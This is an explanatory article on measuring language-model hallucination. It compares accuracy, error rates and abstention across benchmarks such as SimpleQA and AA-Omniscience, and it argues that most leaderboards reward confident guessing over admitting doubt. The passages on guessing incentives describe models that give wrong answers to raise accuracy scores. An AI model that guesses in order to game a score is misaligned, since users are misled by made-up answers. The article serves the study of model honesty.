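| Abstains when in doubt | 45 | 15 | 40 | 60% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Abstains at random | 25 | 15 | 60 | 40% | 37.5% | 20.0% |

All three trained models have a hallucination rate of 15%. One can identify the model that learned more by its higher accuracy, and the one that abstains at random by its error rate among attempted answers, which has not fallen with training.

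The last column shows how often the old model would be wrong if the developer changed only how many questions it attempts. If the developer hid its 40 less confident answers, the model would attempt 40% of the questions and get 20% of those wrong. If it answered all 100 questions, it would get 46% wrong. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions attempted gives a rising curve.

A developer can move a model along its own curve without training it, by changing the confidence threshold for showing an answer. So training has helped only if the new model falls below the old curve. The model that abstains when in doubt falls below it, with an error rate of 25% where the old model would have had about 32%. The model that abstains at random falls well above the curve, and its developer would have done better to keep the old model and hide its less confident answers.

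A model below the curve may have learned new facts or become better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. Making both models answer every question helps to show which happened. If the new model still gets 54% right, it probably has not learned more facts than the old one.

Calibration error can't replace these measures because it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it hallucinates every time. A model that states 0% confidence but is always right never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration.

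For long answers, the equivalent of accuracy is the number of correct claims. The binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used made biographies much shorter but removed almost no correct claims. A model could also halve its errors by stopping halfway through, but it would then make only half as many correct claims.

### A model that looked less knowledgeable

Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to two small OpenAI models, first without instructions about guessing and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

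| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini would rank above GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard based on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score had come from caution. That caution was mostly justified, because when told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions out of every 100 but got only about 6 more right.

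Even a simple accuracy figure depends on the test conditions. In its own testing, reported in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI found that GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) had an accuracy of 22% and an abstention rate of 52%. Kalai and colleagues measured 16% and 63% on the same test without instructions to guess. A 6-point difference in accuracy between two models in separate reports could therefore come from the testing alone.

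### Most leaderboards give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues selected ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks where saying that you can't find a fix scores the same as submitting a broken one.

The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could easily fall in the lower band, so even this test may give a made-up answer a higher score.

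Language models also grade many tests that have a definite answer, and they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct. This creates another incentive for a model to write a long, confident answer rather than briefly say that it doesn't know.

Some tests do reward abstention. The Stanford project HELM, which runs one of the four leaderboards, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. In one question, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. But that test isn't part of HELM's main ranking of capabilities. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests can't offset the incentive to guess created by the many tests that developers use to compare models.

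This has changed somewhat since then. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely cited ranking called the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, accuracy on a set of factual questions counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate on the same questions counts for 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer.

Under those weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest gets 6 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating, 11 in total. If it guessed on the rest and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would rise to 70%, but it would get no points for not hallucinating and end with 7. If only accuracy counted, guessing would raise its score from 6 to 7.

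Artificial Analysis has also changed a test of legal work so that a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Checking whether two answers agree

Kalai and colleagues then tested how scoring affects the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used SimpleQA again, with four large models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) run at default settings in February 2026. They caution that the experiment isn't a controlled comparison between developers.

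The model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains. The method involves no training, so the parameters stay the same and the model can't have learned any new facts.

The two published scores are accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, which are enough to calculate the error and abstention rates. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43, so it got about 28% of the questions wrong and abstained on about 1%. With the check, it scored 0.61 and 0.52, so it got 9% wrong and abstained on 30%.

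| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

Gemini's hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds, entirely because a check withheld some of its answers. The check did better than chance at picking out wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, whereas removing 29 answers at random would have removed about 8 wrong ones and 21 right ones.

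The check made the remaining answers much more reliable, so a user who cares about errors would probably want it. But a developer who judges models by accuracy would see a 3 to 13 point drop and might well reject the check.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. The prompt might state that "I don't know" earns 50% credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 0, the instruction is to make a best guess.

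The table gives the average scores without and with the agreement check, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
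| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score when the rule was unstated and there was no penalty, but raised every score when the rule was stated. With the rule stated, the developer no longer has to choose between a higher headline score and fewer hallucinations.

Part of this reversal comes from a change in method. When the question included an instruction never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. That is a reasonable use of the stated rule, because a system should always answer when wrong answers aren't penalized. But the original check, applied unchanged, would still have withheld right answers and lowered accuracy.

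The third column also shows that a penalty favours the check even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the penalty gives the model a chance to adjust. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the penalty of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when the question asked for a guess. If the test had left its rule unstated, Claude's caution would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

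Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, for which the confidence thresholds are 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been told to answer only if it was more than 90% confident.

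The check raised the scores at these penalties too. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to read a penalty from the prompt, and it also adjusted too little, so the problem isn't limited to models without such training.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks for a lift's weight limit doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. An open rubric therefore measures whether a model *can* adjust its caution when told the stakes. A test with an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use, but the tester has to decide how bad each error is. Both kinds of test also sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, which leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1931".

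### Gemini 4 and Claude on the same questions

Independent tests can similarly separate accuracy from caution in the models on sale in late 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it had tried were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

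In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. It reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score, which is zero when a model has as many wrong answers as right ones. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also used a net score, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues.

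The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers. It estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained.

Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can get worse when the model learns more. A model with 50 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 60% (30 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly). If it learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to skip, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 75% (30 of 40).

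Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, one can calculate the remaining figures, though only approximately because the published numbers are rounded.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
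|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, out of all responses that weren't correct | 69% | 11% |

Claude gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses more than about half a point, Gemini scores higher. The figures don't show that Gemini could answer fewer questions correctly, because it might have got some of the skipped questions right, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

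Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it isn't among the top three for net score, where Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, so Argon's net score can't be higher than 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Argon must have got at most about half the questions right, and abstained or answered only partly on roughly half or more. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would rank Argon first and could easily miss how often it didn't give a full answer.

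No OpenAI model was in the top three on any of the three measures.

Developers might train their models on the questions in public tests. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private sets. The scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models gained from seeing the public questions.

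### OpenAI's internal figures

OpenAI's recent claims are harder to interpret. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in the company's internal evaluation, compared with 12.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't report accuracy or abstention. If the rates are shares of all questions, the earlier model could have achieved the same fall by withholding two-thirds of its answers at random. That is very unlikely to have happened, but the newer model may still be much more cautious.

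Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives error rates for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October 2026, on an internal set of prompts that tend to provoke mistakes. *Effort* is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The older model's figure at maximum effort is calculated from a reported fall of 18 points.

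| Effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

The fall from 53.6% to 16.7% is in the error rate on difficult prompts, so it does not show how much less often the chatbot hallucinates in general. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversation. Help Net Security gives no abstention rate either. OpenAI says the new model is more likely to admit its limitations, so some of the improvement could come from admitting doubt and some from knowing or working out more.

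The choice of prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. SimpleQA, for example, includes only questions that at least one of several GPT-4 models got wrong while OpenAI was building the test, according to a correction to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases SimpleQA benchmark to test AI model factual accuracy* (2024).

Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right, but their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 60%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller. But if OpenAI chose its error-inducing prompts because older models had failed on them, some of Terra's improvement over its predecessor would come from how the prompts were chosen.

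### Search, effort and size

Wei and colleagues could attribute their results to the reward because they changed little else between training runs. Two successive commercial models usually differ in many ways besides the reward.

Web search alone can greatly reduce hallucination rates. In 2025, OpenAI tested seven of its models on FactScore biographies without browsing, and their hallucination rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing, the rates for five of those models ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%. The second range leaves out two models, but nobody had retrained the other five between the tests. A reader who compares an older model without search to a newer one with search would wrongly credit training with much of the improvement.

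Reasoning effort can affect the error rate just as much. Raising it from low to maximum lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate by about 31 points, with no change to the model's parameters. With both models at maximum effort, the new model's rate was a further 18 points lower. Comparing Terra at low effort with the new model at maximum effort would therefore overstate the new model's improvement, showing a fall of about 49 points instead of 18.

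Even those 18 points can't be attributed to a reward for abstaining. Such a reward may have contributed, but the new model may also have learned from different text, and reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming may have made it better at checking its own work. The error rates don't separate these effects.

Size strongly affects how many factual questions a model answers correctly. In OpenAI's original SimpleQA results from 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 8.6%. Abstaining at the right times is a separate ability. Smaller Claude models declined to answer more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, leaving about 35% unanswered.

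OpenAI suggests that it can even be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge has to assess each one separately. A larger model may therefore give more correct answers, but also more wrong ones on subjects it has only partly learned, even if its developer hasn't changed the reward.
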